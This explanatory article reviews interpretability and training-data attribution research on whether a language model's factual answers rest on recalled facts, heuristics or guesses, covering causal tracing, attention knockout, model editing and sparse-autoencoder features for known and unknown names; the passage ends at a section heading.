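# Can Interpretability Tell Whether a Model's Answer Rests on Learned Facts or on Generative Patterns?

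## What does it mean for an answer to rest on a learned fact?

A large language model is a program that writes text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. Developers make one by adjusting billions of numbers, called weights, until it predicts a vast body of existing text well. The weights then hold much factual information, which researchers call parametric knowledge to distinguish it from information that a user supplies in the prompt. They also hold general patterns, such as which kinds of names go with which countries and which words tend to follow "was born in". A model can use either to answer a factual question. One way to find out which it used is interpretability, the study of what happens inside such models. Another is to search the training text for the source of the answer.

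Current models recall many facts. In *When the Text Is Silent* (2026), Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash gave the right age for 97.1% and 99.2% of the public figures they recognised. When given invented names, however, Claude claimed to know the person 5.1% of the time and Gemini 19.9%. When a name differed slightly from a famous one, Claude took it for the famous person in 66.0% of cases and Gemini in 95.3%, though some of these may be sensible readings of a misspelling. The wording of an answer is a weak sign of whether it is correct. *Wrong with Confidence* (2026) found that models hedged in 24.7% of wrong answers and 11.1% of right ones, so a reader who relies on hedges will miss about three errors in four.

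Saynova, Hagström and colleagues (2024), in *Fact Recall, Heuristics or Pure Guesswork?*, illustrate the problem with the prompt "Astrid Lindgren was born in", which a model correctly completes with "Sweden". The output would be the same whether the model had learned this fact from text about Lindgren, had learned only that people with Swedish-sounding names tend to come from Sweden, or had put a likely country after "was born in" and happened to be right.

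### How a model arrives at the next word

A model cuts text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given the tokens so far, it assigns every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. Software then selects one, appends it to the text and runs the calculation again. The probability of a passage is therefore the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each conditional on the tokens before it. The procedure is the same whether the text is a date of birth or a line of a fairy tale.

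Between the prompt and the probabilities lies a stack of layers. The model in *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* (2026) is of an ordinary build. It has 32 layers, and at each of them it represents every token by a list of 4,096 numbers. That list is the token's hidden state. It begins as a stored code for the token, and each layer adds to it in two steps. Writing h for the hidden state:

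h′ = h + attention(h)

next h = h′ + MLP(h′)

The attention sublayer moves information between tokens. Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024), in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*, describe how each of several attention heads computes a weight for every earlier position, collects information from those positions in proportion to the weights, and adds the result to the current token's state. This is how information about "Lindgren" can reach the last word, "in", where the model makes its prediction. Only this last position has access to the whole prompt.

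The second sublayer, the MLP (multilayer perceptron, or feed-forward network), works on each token separately. Ferrando and colleagues present it as a kind of memory made of keys and values. Each unit has a key, a pattern it detects in the incoming hidden state, and a value, a list of numbers it adds to the state according to how strongly the pattern is present. Units that respond to "Astrid Lindgren" could add numbers that favour "Sweden", and so could units that respond to Scandinavian surnames in general. In their survey *Understanding AI from the Inside*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) likewise write that attention does most of the routing of information and that MLPs often retrieve facts. A retrieved pattern would still pass through the same kind of component as a retrieved fact.

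After the last layer, the model converts the final hidden state into one score per token in the vocabulary. It turns the scores into probabilities by a fixed rule:

probability of a token = exp(its score) / sum of exp(score) over all tokens

Every sublayer adds to the same running total, so the score for "Sweden" is a sum of many contributions, and a fact about Lindgren and a pattern about surnames can both raise it at once. For some answers, a clean division between recall and pattern is therefore an idealisation. The probabilities also always add up to one, so a language model can't return an empty result, as a database does when an entry is missing. An unfamiliar name only changes how the model divides the probability among the tokens. The model can write "I don't know", but only if those tokens have a high enough probability.

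*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) explains why a plausible falsehood so often gets the higher probability. The argument starts with an easier task, sorting statements into valid and invalid ones. Any language model can be used as a sorter by counting a statement as valid when the model gives it more than a set probability. Kalai and colleagues prove that the model's rate of false output is at least roughly twice this sorter's error rate, up to correction terms that are small for facts like birthdays. Because birthdays follow no pattern, no sorter can judge the birthday of someone the training text never mentions, so the model has to get some of them wrong. If 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear there exactly once, a model that has had only its first round of training should get at least 20% of birthdays wrong. Later training could teach it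 to say "I don't know", but most benchmarks give a point for a correct answer and nothing for "I don't know", so a guess can raise the score and never lowers it.

*Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (Kalai and Vempala, 2023), which gave an earlier version of this result, also found no statistical reason for models to state falsehoods about facts that tend to appear more than once in training. A famous author's birthplace is such a fact, so a model can learn it, and a large one very probably has. Even so, the model may not have used that fact when it gave a particular answer of "Sweden".

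### Recall, heuristic, guess and generic continuation

*Recall* means answering from an association the model learned in training between this subject and this attribute. For the Lindgren prompt, the association is between Astrid Lindgren and a birthplace in Sweden. The association need not be a memorised sentence, and a model that recalls the fact should be able to give it for many phrasings of the prompt.

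A *heuristic* is a shallow learned pattern that can give a right or a wrong answer, such as inferring Sweden from the sound of "Lindgren". Invented people make such patterns visible because a model cannot have learned anything about them. Saynova and colleagues collected examples from GPT-2 XL, a small, older model. It gave Ukraine as the citizenship of the made-up "Serok Nuvrome", apparently because of the name. It gave Canada for "Balo Windhair" because it tends to complete "has a citizenship of" with Canada, whoever the subject is. It completed "Olre Hellspirit was originally from" with "Hell", which is part of the surname.

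A *guess* is an answer of the right type, such as a country where the prompt calls for one, that the model does not stably associate with the subject. The sign of a guess is that it changes when the question is repeated or rephrased. Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 three times for the birthday of Adam Kalai, one of the paper's authors, and told it to answer only if it knew. It answered 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, but his birthday is in autumn. Similarly, a model that guesses at Lindgren's birthplace might give Sweden after "was born in" and Denmark after "is originally from". The difference between a guess and a heuristic is a matter of degree. A bias towards a common country can be strong enough to survive rephrasing, and Saynova and colleagues then count it as a heuristic.

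Finally, the model may not be answering a factual question. For example, it may continue "Astrid Lindgren was born in" with "a" or "the" to begin describing a farmhouse. This is *generic text continuation*, which researchers use mainly as a baseline where the model has no fact to retrieve.

A correct answer alone does not show that a model recalled a fact, yet early studies of how models store facts selected their examples by correctness. One widely used set contains 1,209 prompts that GPT-2 XL completes correctly. Saynova and colleagues found that 510 of these answers might rest on heuristics. About 365, including some of the same ones, concerned subjects so obscure that the model had probably not memorised the fact. The filters detect only that a heuristic was available, so the model may not have used one. Even so, a large part of the set cannot serve as unambiguous evidence about recall.

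### Origin and truth

An answer's origin and its truth are different properties, and a clear definition of *hallucination* helps keep them apart. The literature uses the word loosely. *Hallucinations in LLMs* (Lamba, Tiwari and Gaur, 2026) applies it to content that is incorrect, contradictory, or made up without a reliable basis, which mixes falsity with lack of grounding. Here, a hallucination is a false statement that a model presents as fact, whatever process produced it.

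A false answer can still draw on what a model has learned about the subject. *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* (Cheang, Chan and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes two kinds of false answer. An *associated hallucination* is driven by a strong learned association with the subject. For example, a model may complete "Barack Obama was born in the city of" with "Chicago" instead of "Honolulu", because Obama and Chicago occur together so often in its training text. An *unassociated hallucination* depends little on anything the model has learned about the subject. For example, a model with no information about anyone named Brenda Johnston may complete "Brenda Johnston was born in the city of" with "Portland".

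| | True answer | False answer |
|---|---|---|
| **Recalled:** a learned association with the subject drives the answer | Lindgren, "Sweden", from what the model learned about Lindgren's birth | Obama, "Chicago", from a strong association between the two |
| **Not recalled:** a heuristic or a guess drives the answer | Lindgren, "Sweden", from the sound of the name or by luck | Johnston, "Portland", a typical city for the prompt |

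The Obama cell stretches the definition of recall a little, because the model has applied a real association about where Obama lived and worked to a question about where he was born. A stricter case would be a model that learned a false birthplace from training documents that stated it, and then gave a wrong answer by correctly recalling what it had learned.

Accuracy scores don't distinguish lucky guesses from supported answers. *Why Didn't It Check?* (2026) isolates lucky guesses by pairing each prompt with two hidden versions of the facts, one that makes a given answer true and one that makes it false. The model sees identical text in both. Of 21 answers that the models gave without support, ten were wrong and eleven were right by accident. This shows that the same unsupported answer can be marked right or wrong depending on the hidden facts, but the near-even split follows from the design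 and doesn't estimate how often guesses succeed in ordinary use.

A wrong answer also does not prove that the fact is missing from the weights. *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?* (2026) separates errors that persist however the question is worded from errors that disappear when it is reworded. Hu, Tong and colleagues (2026) give examples of the second kind in *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate*. They described a scientist in terms that fit two similar candidates, then added a fact that rules one of them out. Error rates ranged from 2.50% to 37.23% across eight configurations of recent GPT, Gemini, Claude and DeepSeek models, and many errors occurred even though the model answered separate questions about the relevant facts correctly. This evidence comes from answers alone, so it cannot identify which association prevailed inside the model, but it does mean that showing a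 fact is in the weights is not enough to show that a given answer came from it.

Whether a recalled true answer counts as knowledge is a further question. Philosophers define knowledge in different ways, but most definitions exclude at least lucky guesses.

### Two families of tools

One family of methods reads or alters the model's hidden states. A *probe* is a small classifier trained to predict some property from hidden states, such as whether the model will correctly complete "Astrid Lindgren was born in". The researcher collects hidden states from thousands of such prompts, labels each by whether the model answered correctly, and tests the classifier on prompts it has not seen. Barez and colleagues warn that a probe's success shows only that the information is present in the hidden states. The model may never use it, and the probe may have picked up a correlated property. If most correct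 answers concern famous people, a probe for correctness may be detecting fame. A *feature* is a direction in the hidden states that is active for one recognisable kind of input, such as mentions of Sweden. Researchers often find features with a sparse autoencoder, a second network that learns to rebuild each hidden state from a few entries in a large dictionary of directions.

A *causal intervention* goes further than reading the computation by changing or blocking part of it and measuring whether the answer changes. In activation patching, which *A Circuit for Plural Reference* (2026) describes as one of the field's founding techniques, a researcher replaces the hidden state of a chosen token with a corrupted one. Cheang and colleagues instead block attention from the tokens of the subject's name. If the probability of "Sweden" falls sharply in either case, the name mattered, but the model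 may have used a fact about Lindgren or only the sound of the surname. For this reason, Saynova and colleagues built separate sets of prompts for the four kinds of completion before comparing what happens inside the model.

The other family is *training data attribution*, which links an output to particular training documents. Its simpler branch searches the training text for word sequences that also occur in the answer. Such a search can cover trillions of tokens, but a phrase like "was born in Sweden" will match text about many other people. Ideally, the search would find an *entailing document*, one that states or implies the fact, such as a biography that places Lindgren's birth near the Swedish town of Vimmerby. The second branch estimates *influence*, which is how the model's output would change if a document were absent from training or appeared more often. A document can have influence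 without sharing any wording with the answer. Barez and colleagues treat the two branches as complementary, since a matching passage may not have shaped the answer.

### Measuring a detector

Researchers usually score a detector by its AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), the chance that it ranks a random positive case above a random negative one. Suppose a detector of false answers gives three false answers the scores 0.9, 0.6 and 0.4, and three true answers 0.7, 0.3 and 0.2. The false answer scores higher in seven of the nine possible pairs of a false and a true answer, so the AUROC is 7/9, or about 0.78. Random guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. The hedges in *Wrong with Confidence* separate correct from incorrect answers with an AUROC of up to 0.56.

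A detector's score depends on what counts as a positive case, and a detector of origin can seem to detect truth. In an imaginary set of 100 answers, the model recalls 70, of which 60 are true and 10 false. The other 30 come from heuristics and guesses, and 10 of those are true and 20 false. A perfect detector of origin flags these 30. If it is used to find false answers, it catches 20 of the 30 false ones and wrongly flags 10 of the 70 true ones, for an AUROC of 0.76 with ties counted as half. If the questions instead concern mostly famous people, the model might recall 95 answers (80 true, 15 false) and guess five (two true, three false). The detector is still perfect on origin, but its AUROC for truth drops to 0.57. A perfect detector of truth would not reliably identify origin, because it would mark "Sweden" as true whether the model had recalled it or guessed.

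Something similar happens in real models. Cheang and colleagues tested five signals for detecting false answers from LLaMA-3-8B, three of them probes on its internal states. The signals' AUROC was between 0.86 and 0.93 when the false answers were unassociated hallucinations like "Portland", but between 0.48 and 0.69 when they were associated hallucinations like "Chicago".

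## Does a recalled fact leave a different trace inside the model from a guess?

On average, a recalled fact leaves a different trace from a guess, at least in the three older models that Saynova and colleagues tested. They used causal tracing and attention knockout, two techniques that other researchers had developed to find out how models retrieve facts. When the models recalled a fact, their answers depended far more on what they had computed about the subject than when they guessed. However, the traces overlap too much to show reliably whether an individual answer was recalled or guessed, and part of the difference may come from how familiar the subjects were.

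### Causal tracing

Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, introduced causal tracing to find the hidden states that matter most when a model completes a factual prompt. For a prompt such as "The Space Needle is in downtown", the procedure runs the model in three ways:

1. In the clean run, the researcher records every hidden state and the probability of "Seattle".
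2. In the corrupted run, the researcher adds random noise to the stored codes for "Space Needle" before the first layer. The model loses information about the subject, and the probability of "Seattle" usually falls.
3. In the restored run, the noise stays, but the researcher puts back one hidden state from the clean run, at one token and one layer, and lets the model continue from there.

If the probability recovers, the restored state carried information that the answer needed. Repeating the third run for every token and layer produces a map of influential states. Two differences summarise the result:

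total effect = P("Seattle", clean) − P("Seattle", corrupted)

indirect effect = P("Seattle", restored) − P("Seattle", corrupted)

*Does Localization Inform Editing?* (Hase, Bansal and colleagues, 2023) gives an example in which noise cut the probability of "Seattle" from 0.923 to 0.001, a total effect of 0.922. If restoring one state then raised the probability to 0.4, that state's indirect effect would be 0.399.

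Meng and colleagues traced 1,000 factual statements through the 48 layers of GPT-2 XL. Adding noise to the embeddings of the subject's name lowered the probability of the right answer by 18.6 percentage points on average. Restoring a single hidden state, that of the name's last token at layer 15, recovered 8.7 of those points. This token is the first position at which the model has processed the whole name. States at the end of the prompt also mattered in the last layers, as expected, since the model makes its prediction there.

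To see which sublayers mattered at the subject's last token, Meng and colleagues restored attention outputs and MLP outputs separately. The effect peaked at 6.6 points for MLPs and 1.6 for attention. They also restored early hidden states while keeping the later MLPs at that token in their corrupted condition, and the lowest layers then lost their effect. Freezing attention instead did not cause a similar loss. They concluded that MLPs in the middle layers take a representation of the subject as input and output memorized properties of it, which attention later copies to the end of the prompt.

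### Attention knockout and the three stages of recall

Geva, Bastings and colleagues (2023), in *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models*, asked when this information travels to the last token. Only attention moves information between tokens, so they blocked chosen attention links and measured how far the answer's probability fell. In "Beats Music is owned by", for example, they could stop the last token, "by", from attending to "Beats Music". They blocked each link by setting its raw attention score to minus infinity, which gives it an attention weight of zero. They did this across nine neighbouring layers at a time in GPT-2 XL and five in GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters, because the information could otherwise move between the tokens in a nearby layer.

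Blocking the subject in the middle and upper layers cut the answer's probability by up to 60%. Blocking the other words, such as "is owned by", in earlier layers cut it by 35% to 45%. Geva and colleagues used these results and further experiments to develop a three-stage account of recall.

In the first stage, MLPs in the early layers add information about the subject to the hidden state of its last token. Geva and colleagues observed this by converting the state directly into word scores, as if it had come from the final layer. For "Iron Man", the top words included "Marvel", "Ultron" and "Stark". In the upper layers, close to half of the top 50 words for a subject also appeared in Wikipedia passages about it. Cancelling the early MLPs reduced this share by about 88%, while cancelling attention reduced it by less than 30%. The added words are associated with the subject but need not reflect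 facts about it. For Sukarno, Indonesia's first president, they included "Thailand" and "Bangkok".

In the second stage, information about the relation ("is owned by") moves to the last token. In the third, the last token uses it to extract the matching attribute from the enriched subject. For 68.2% of prompts, at least one attention sublayer promoted the model's final answer above every other word. In the subject's state, the same word ranked only about 1,000th on average, so attention was selecting an attribute rather than copying the strongest one. When Geva and colleagues blocked attention to the subject, that share of prompts fell to 30.2%.

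Both studies looked only at prompts that the model completed correctly, and took each correct answer as a case of recall.

### Sorting answers by how the model reached them

Saynova and colleagues argued that correct answers mix several processes, and built a method called PRISM to separate them. It applies three criteria to each prompt and answer:

1. Is the model completing a fact? The prompt must name a subject and a relation, and the answer must be of the right type, such as a place. This rules out continuations like "the".
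2. Is the model confident? The same answer must be among its top three for at least five phrasings of the prompt. An answer that appears for only one phrasing counts as unconfident.
3. Does the answer avoid heuristics? One filter looks for overlap between the answer and the subject's name. Another asks the model in which country or city the name is common. The last replaces the subject with a word like "he" or "it" and checks whether the answer still comes up.

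For the third criterion, PRISM uses Wikipedia page views from 2019 to estimate whether the model has memorised the fact. A fact counts as probably memorised if its subject scores above 1,000. The criteria yield four kinds of completion, which Saynova and colleagues collected separately for GPT-2 XL, Llama 2 7B and Llama 2 13B.

| Kind | Subjects | Requirement for the answer | Example from GPT-2 XL |
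|---|---|---|---|
| Exact recall | Real and popular | Correct, confident, no sign of a heuristic | "Thomas Ong is a citizen of": Singapore |
| Heuristic | Invented | Confident, with one kind of heuristic detected | "Hirashima Hideyoshi, who has a citizenship of": Japan |
| Guess | Real and obscure | Right type, but unconfident | "Sonar Kollektiv originated in": Russia (in fact Berlin) |
| Generic text | Subjects of Wikipedia articles | No fact called for | "Benjamin later joined a number of": other |

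Saynova and colleagues audited the 1,209 earlier test items with the same filters. Of the 510 answers that might have rested on heuristics, the wording of the prompt could explain 335, the person's name could explain 155, and either could explain the other 20. Some prompts made the answer easy to predict without the name. For example, a model can complete "professionally plays the sport of ice" with almost no information about the player. Only about 478 items passed both the heuristic and the popularity checks. Even these may include guesses, because the set has only one phrasing per fact and so can't be used to test whether an answer stays the same when the prompt is reworded.

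### How the traces differed

In causal tracing, restoring the middle-layer MLPs at the subject's last token brought back much of the lost probability for exact recall, as Meng and colleagues had found. The other kinds of completion showed no such clear peak. For guesses and generic text, the influential states were at the prompt's last token in the late layers, and for heuristics no position stood out.

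Saynova and colleagues then traced a mix of prompts that was about one-third recall, one-third heuristics and one-third guesses. The averaged trace again showed the peak at the subject, although two-thirds of the prompts came from groups that lacked it. So an average over correct answers can look like recall even when most of the answers come from heuristics or guesses.

Attention knockout in GPT-2 XL also separated the groups. The table shows the largest drop in the answer's probability from blocking the last token's attention to either the subject or the other words.

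| Kind | Subject blocked | Other words blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Exact recall | About 80% | 15% to 45% |
| Guess | About 40% | About 50% |
| Generic text | About 7% | About 50% |
| Heuristic | Little or no fall | About 20% |

The recall figure for the subject is higher than the 60% that Geva and colleagues measured on correct answers in general, which fits the idea that their sample mixed recall with guesses. Guesses also depend on the subject, though less, which makes sense if the model adds up evidence from several sources. *Summing Up the Facts* (2024) examined prompts of the form "plays the sport of" and found some attention heads that draw attributes from the subject, others that promote answers suited to the relation, and mixed heads that do both. The subject heads can also bring up attributes unrelated to the question. A guess could then be an answer that comes mostly from the relation,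 which favors sports in general, and only slightly from the subject.

The heuristic row is harder to explain. If the model infers "Japan" from the sound of "Hideyoshi", the name must matter, yet blocking attention to it barely changed the answer. When Saynova and colleagues split the group, blocking slightly lowered the probability of answers based on names and clearly raised the probability of answers based on the prompt's wording. They suggest that the model has stored nothing about an invented person, so the late layers have nothing to extract. The name could still have affected the answer earlier. Geva and colleagues warn that information can leak to other tokens in layers below the blocked ones, and a cue as simple as the style of a name might well leak this way. A small drop under knockout is therefore weak evidence that the subject's name played no part.

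Saynova and colleagues tested whether the traces could identify individual cases by training a small neural network to sort completions into the four kinds. Its input was the indirect effect at every layer for the first and last subject tokens and the last token of the prompt. Its accuracy was between 72% and 78%, compared with 25% for chance. Generic text was the easiest to identify. On the other three kinds, the results for GPT-2 XL work out to 502 correct out of 750, or 67%.

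The classifier's errors matter to anyone who wants to certify an answer as recalled. In the GPT-2 XL test, which had 250 cases of each kind, it labelled 225 cases as recall. Of these, 180 were recall, 28 were heuristics, 15 were guesses and two were generic text, so the label was right 80% of the time. The rarer recall is among the cases, the lower that share would be. The classifier missed the other 70 cases of recall, mostly by calling them heuristics. The method also needs a lot of computation, since tracing three tokens through 48 layers takes 144 restored runs for a single answer.

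### Other explanations for the difference

PRISM labels its prompts using proxies that also sort them by how well known their subjects are. All the recall prompts concern popular subjects, all the guesses obscure ones, and all the heuristic prompts people and things that do not exist. A signal of how familiar the subject is would therefore separate these groups well, even if it carried no information about whether the model used the particular fact. A better test would compare recalled and guessed answers about equally famous people. PRISM does not allow this comparison because it discards popular subjects when it collects guesses.

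Page views are also only a rough guide to what a model has memorized. A model may have learned a fact about an obscure person from one clear document, or may have missed one about a celebrity. Consistency across phrasings is a rough guide too, because a heuristic can be as stable as a memory. Saynova and colleagues checked confident GPT-2 XL answers about invented subjects and found 1,771 in which the filters detected no heuristic. In some, the model seems to have confused the subject with a real person, as when it linked the invented "Nina Schopenhauer" to philosophy. If the subject were real and popular, PRISM could count an answer based on such an undetected shortcut as recall.

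Confidence also confounds the comparison. Recalled answers have to be stable and guesses unstable, so the comparison is partly between high-confidence and low-confidence answers. Saynova and colleagues rescaled the effects so that a few high-probability answers would not dominate, but when they traced only low-probability answers, the last token of the prompt became more important. They suggest that their test of confidence needs improvement, or that models may process low-probability answers differently. Some of the guesses were also only the model's second or third choice. For example, GPT-2 XL ranked "Ohio" second as a completion of "Joseph Clay was originally from", so the trace describes a word that the model would not normally have given.

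The noise in causal tracing may also exaggerate the contrast. Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, compared noise with a gentler way of corrupting the prompt, replacing the subject with a similar one ("The Colosseum" for "The Eiffel Tower"). On 145 pairs of factual prompts in GPT-2 XL, the middle-layer MLP peak was two to five times higher with noise than with replacement, where it hardly stood out. They attribute this to noise giving the model inputs unlike its training data, which may disrupt its normal functioning, though they do not call the noise results illusory. PRISM used noise throughout its causal tracing. The knockout results do not depend on noise, so they are the stronger evidence that recall and guessing differ.

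The prompts also cover only seven relations, such as place of birth and field of work, in short English templates that put the subject first and end just before the answer. Users rarely ask questions in this form, and a long answer may contain many facts that the model reached in different ways.

### Do newer models show the same trace?

Later tracing studies in newer models have had mixed results. *Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?* (Choe, Cho and colleagues, 2025) examined 17 models, using 100 correctly completed prompts for each. In GPT and LLaMA models, the early MLPs at the subject's last token mattered most, as in the older studies. In Qwen-based models, the early attention layers mattered more.

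The Qwen result depends on the test. Restoring the attention outputs had a large effect, but putting corrupted attention outputs back into an otherwise restored run did little damage. Choe and colleagues attributed the discrepancy to a weakness of the second test. They then ran a third, setting the outputs of five neighbouring layers to zero, which again pointed to attention. *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) found the older pattern, with MLPs dominant at the subject's last token, in all four models it traced, some of which fill in masked words instead of writing from left to right.

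Many recent models replace each MLP with a set of smaller networks, called experts, and use only a few of them for each token. *Expert-Aware Causal Tracing of Factual Recall in Sparse MoE Language Models* (Lu, Modarressi and colleagues, 2026) tested two such models, Qwen3-30B-A3B and Mixtral-8x7B, to see whether a fact's effect comes from one expert or from several together. The study measured how much restoring a component raised the score of the right answer relative to a chosen wrong one. The restored components were at the last token of the prompt, unlike the MLP peak in the older studies.

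In Qwen3, one expert out of 128 in layer 44 accounted for 51.4% of the average effect of restoring the whole layer. This effect was specific to the fact, since restoring the output the expert had produced for a different fact did not help. But restoring this expert never made the right answer the model's top prediction. In Mixtral, the expert that Lu and colleagues selected did worse than the other active ones, and only the pair of active experts together had a distinctive effect. A recall detector based on one fixed component would therefore have to be rebuilt for each model, and in some models no single component may be enough.

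These newer results show where a model processes correct answers, but they do not repeat PRISM's comparison. Choe and colleagues again selected prompts by correctness, so their samples probably mix recall with heuristics, as PRISM found in earlier work. The evidence that recall and guesses differ still comes only from GPT-2 XL and the two Llama 2 models.

### Does a trace show where the fact is stored?

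Meng and colleagues took their results as evidence that middle-layer MLPs store facts, and tested this by trying to change a stored fact. Their editing method, ROME (Rank-One Model Editing), treats a weight matrix W in one MLP as a memory that maps keys to values. The key k represents the subject, and the researcher searches for a value v that makes the model give a new answer, such as "Paris" for the location of the Space Needle. ROME then changes W so that Wk = v, disturbing other stored associations as little as possible. On a benchmark of 10,000 facts, 99.8% of edits to GPT-2 XL produced the intended answer.

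Hase and colleagues tested whether the success of such edits confirms that tracing had found the right place. They compared tracing and editing results fact by fact, using 652 facts that GPT-J completes correctly. If an edit works by overwriting the stored fact, it should work best in the layers where tracing finds that fact. In layer 6, the usual layer for ROME in this model, the correlation between tracing effect and editing success was slightly negative, at −0.13, and in most other layers it was near zero. The choice of layer alone explained 94.7% of the variation in editing success, and adding the tracing results raised this only to 94.8%. Edits worked well in almost every layer tested, including layers where tracing found little sign of the fact.

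Wang and Veitch (2025), in *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?*, devised a way to find the best possible edit at a given location in a model. They found that edits at random locations could change behaviour as effectively as retraining the full model. A successful edit is therefore little evidence that the edited location originally held the information.

Niu, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *What does the Knowledge Neuron Thesis Have to do with Knowledge?*, argue that what MLPs store should not be called knowledge. Using methods designed to locate facts, they traced a grammatical choice, between "this" or "that" and "these" or "those", to two units in the language model BERT. They also found that edits to facts were shallow. A model edited to answer "Rome" when asked for the capital of Canada should also answer "Canada" when asked which country has Rome as its capital, but edits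 often failed such reversals. They also failed when a word was replaced with a synonym. Niu and colleagues conclude that MLPs store patterns of word use, some of which happen to express facts.

Comparing recall with guessing doesn't require settling most of this dispute. Hase and colleagues hold that causal tracing gives useful information about which states carry a fact while the model runs, which is a separate question from where an edit would work best. A trace could distinguish recall from guessing without revealing where the fact is stored, just as a fever can indicate an infection without showing where it is. But the pattern must be reliably linked to the process, and that link is only as reliable as PRISM's labels.

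A more serious difficulty is that models may retrieve the same fact by several routes. In *Factual Retrieval in LLMs Is a Redundant, Distributed and Non-Contiguous Process*, Hochman, Shapira and Goldberg (2026) studied 2,000 correct completions from each of two newer models, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3 8B. For a prompt like "The mother tongue of Angela Merkel is", they looked for the smallest set of layers that had to process the name for the model to still answer "German". They replaced the hidden states for Merkel's name in all other layers with those for another person's name, such as Bill Gates.

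The model usually needed several layers, often with gaps between them. On average, the name's hidden state was ready by about layer 5 of 32 in Llama and layer 8 of 36 in Qwen, which agrees with the older finding that models enrich the subject early. In more than 80% of cases, however, Hochman and colleagues also found a second set of layers, usually deeper, that could produce the same answer. They suggest that this redundancy may explain the editing results, since an edit can succeed by changing any step the computation needs, wherever the fact is stored.

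Redundancy would also make a signature of recall harder to find. If a second route takes over when a researcher blocks the first, the answer's probability may barely fall even though the model recalled the fact. Hochman and colleagues do not know whether models use these backup routes in normal operation or only when someone interferes. They also cannot use their method to identify which routes involve recall, because a model could infer "German" from the sound of "Angela Merkel" instead of recalling it.

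## Does the model register whether it recognises what it is asked about?

Researchers have found features in several models that are active mainly for names the model recognises, and others that are active mainly for names it doesn't. Changing these features can make a model refuse a question it could have answered, or invent an answer about someone who doesn't exist. This familiarity signal may explain part of the contrast that Saynova and colleagues found between recall and guessing. But the signal only reflects whether the model recognises the name, and a model can recognise a name without having learned the fact the user wants.

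### Sparse autoencoders

The individual numbers in a hidden state rarely have a clear meaning. Many researchers think that a model represents a property, such as "this is about basketball", as a direction, meaning a particular pattern across the whole list. A sparse autoencoder tries to recover these directions by writing each hidden state x as a weighted sum of dictionary entries d₁, d₂ and so on:

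x ≈ b + a₁d₁ + a₂d₂ + …

Each direction is a feature, each a is the strength with which that feature is active, and b is a constant. Training keeps two quantities small at once:

loss = (error in the rebuilt state)² + λ × (number of active features)

The second term pushes the autoencoder to represent each state with few features, and λ sets how strongly it does so. *Language Defaults Before Content* (2026) applies autoencoders with tens of thousands of features or more to Gemma, Qwen and Llama models, and only hundreds of those features are active at a time. Researchers label a feature by reading the passages that activate it most. The label is their interpretation of what the feature represents, so it needs to be tested.

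*Steering* provides one. The researcher adds a multiple of the feature's direction to the hidden state while the model runs:

new x = x + αd

If d really represents "unknown name", a large enough α should make the model treat a famous name as unfamiliar.

### Features for known and unknown names

Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2025), in *Do I Know This Entity?*, searched for such features in Google's Gemma 2 models with 2 billion and 9 billion parameters. They took 7,487 basketball players, 10,895 films, 7,904 cities and 8,448 songs from Wikidata, a public database, and gave the models prompts such as "The movie 12 Angry Men was directed by". They counted an entity as known if the model got at least two of its attributes right and as unknown if it got all of them wrong, and they discarded the rest. They acknowledge that a few lucky guesses could put an entity in the wrong group.

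They then looked at the hidden state of the last token of each name and gave every feature a score:

separation score = share of known names that activate it − share of unknown names that activate it

A feature that is active on 80% of known names and 5% of unknown ones would score 0.75. For unknown-name features, they reversed the subtraction. To find features that work for more than one kind of entity, they scored each feature separately on players, films, cities and songs, and chose the one whose lowest score was highest, which ruled out features that recognised only basketball players. They also excluded features that were active on more than 2% of tokens in random text.

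The best features were in the middle layers, from around layer 9 in the smaller model. The chosen pair responded to small changes in a name. "Michael Jordan", "12 Angry Men" and "Yellow Submarine" activated the known-name feature, while "Michael Joordan", "20 Angry Men" and "Turquoise Submarine" activated the unknown-name feature.

Ferrando and colleagues also tried the titles of 283 songs released after the models' training data ended, and repeated the work on Llama 3.1 8B, a model from another company. The table shows how often each model's two chosen features were active on these titles.

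| Feature | Gemma 2 2B | Gemma 2 9B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known-name | 6% | 22% | 13.4% |
| Unknown-name | 53% | 55% | 76% |

The difference is in the expected direction in all three models, but in the Gemma models the unknown-name feature failed to activate for nearly half of the songs. The feature being inactive is therefore poor evidence that a model recognises a name. Some of the titles may also have appeared in the training data.

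The predictability of the words explains very little of these features' activity, even though a famous title is easier to complete than an invented one. Ferrando and colleagues found that, on ordinary web text, the correlation between a feature's activity and the probability the model had given to the token was never above 0.067.

### What steering did

To see whether the features affect behaviour, Ferrando and colleagues tested the chat versions of the models, which developers had trained to decline some questions they can't answer. They asked 100 questions about unknown entities of each kind. Gemma 2 2B normally refused some of these questions, but it refused almost all of them when the researchers boosted the unknown-name feature. Refusals fell sharply when they altered the model's weights so that no component could write along the unknown-name direction. Boosting the known-name feature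 reduced refusals only slightly.

Ferrando and colleagues report examples of both effects. The model correctly said that LeBron James was born in Akron, Ohio, but when they boosted the unknown-name feature, it replied that it could not provide personal details such as birthplaces. It normally declined to say when Wilson Brown, an invented player, was born, but when they boosted the known-name feature, it called him a professional baseball player born on 1 August 1994.

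The autoencoders were trained on the base model, before any chat training, but the features they found also controlled refusals in the chat model. This suggests that chat training linked refusal to a recognition signal the base model already had.

The steering was strong, however, with an added vector about twice as large as a typical hidden state in those layers. The results also did not change smoothly with the vector's size. Gemma 2 2B at first said that one unknown player, Leo Barnhorst, was born in Berlin. It declined to answer at steering strengths from 200 to 400, but at 500 it began to describe Barnhorst as a professional soccer player. The effects were weaker in Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B, and in Llama the known-name feature did not reduce refusals at all. So there is better evidence that these features can cause refusal than that they can remove it.

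### How an unfamiliar name weakens recall

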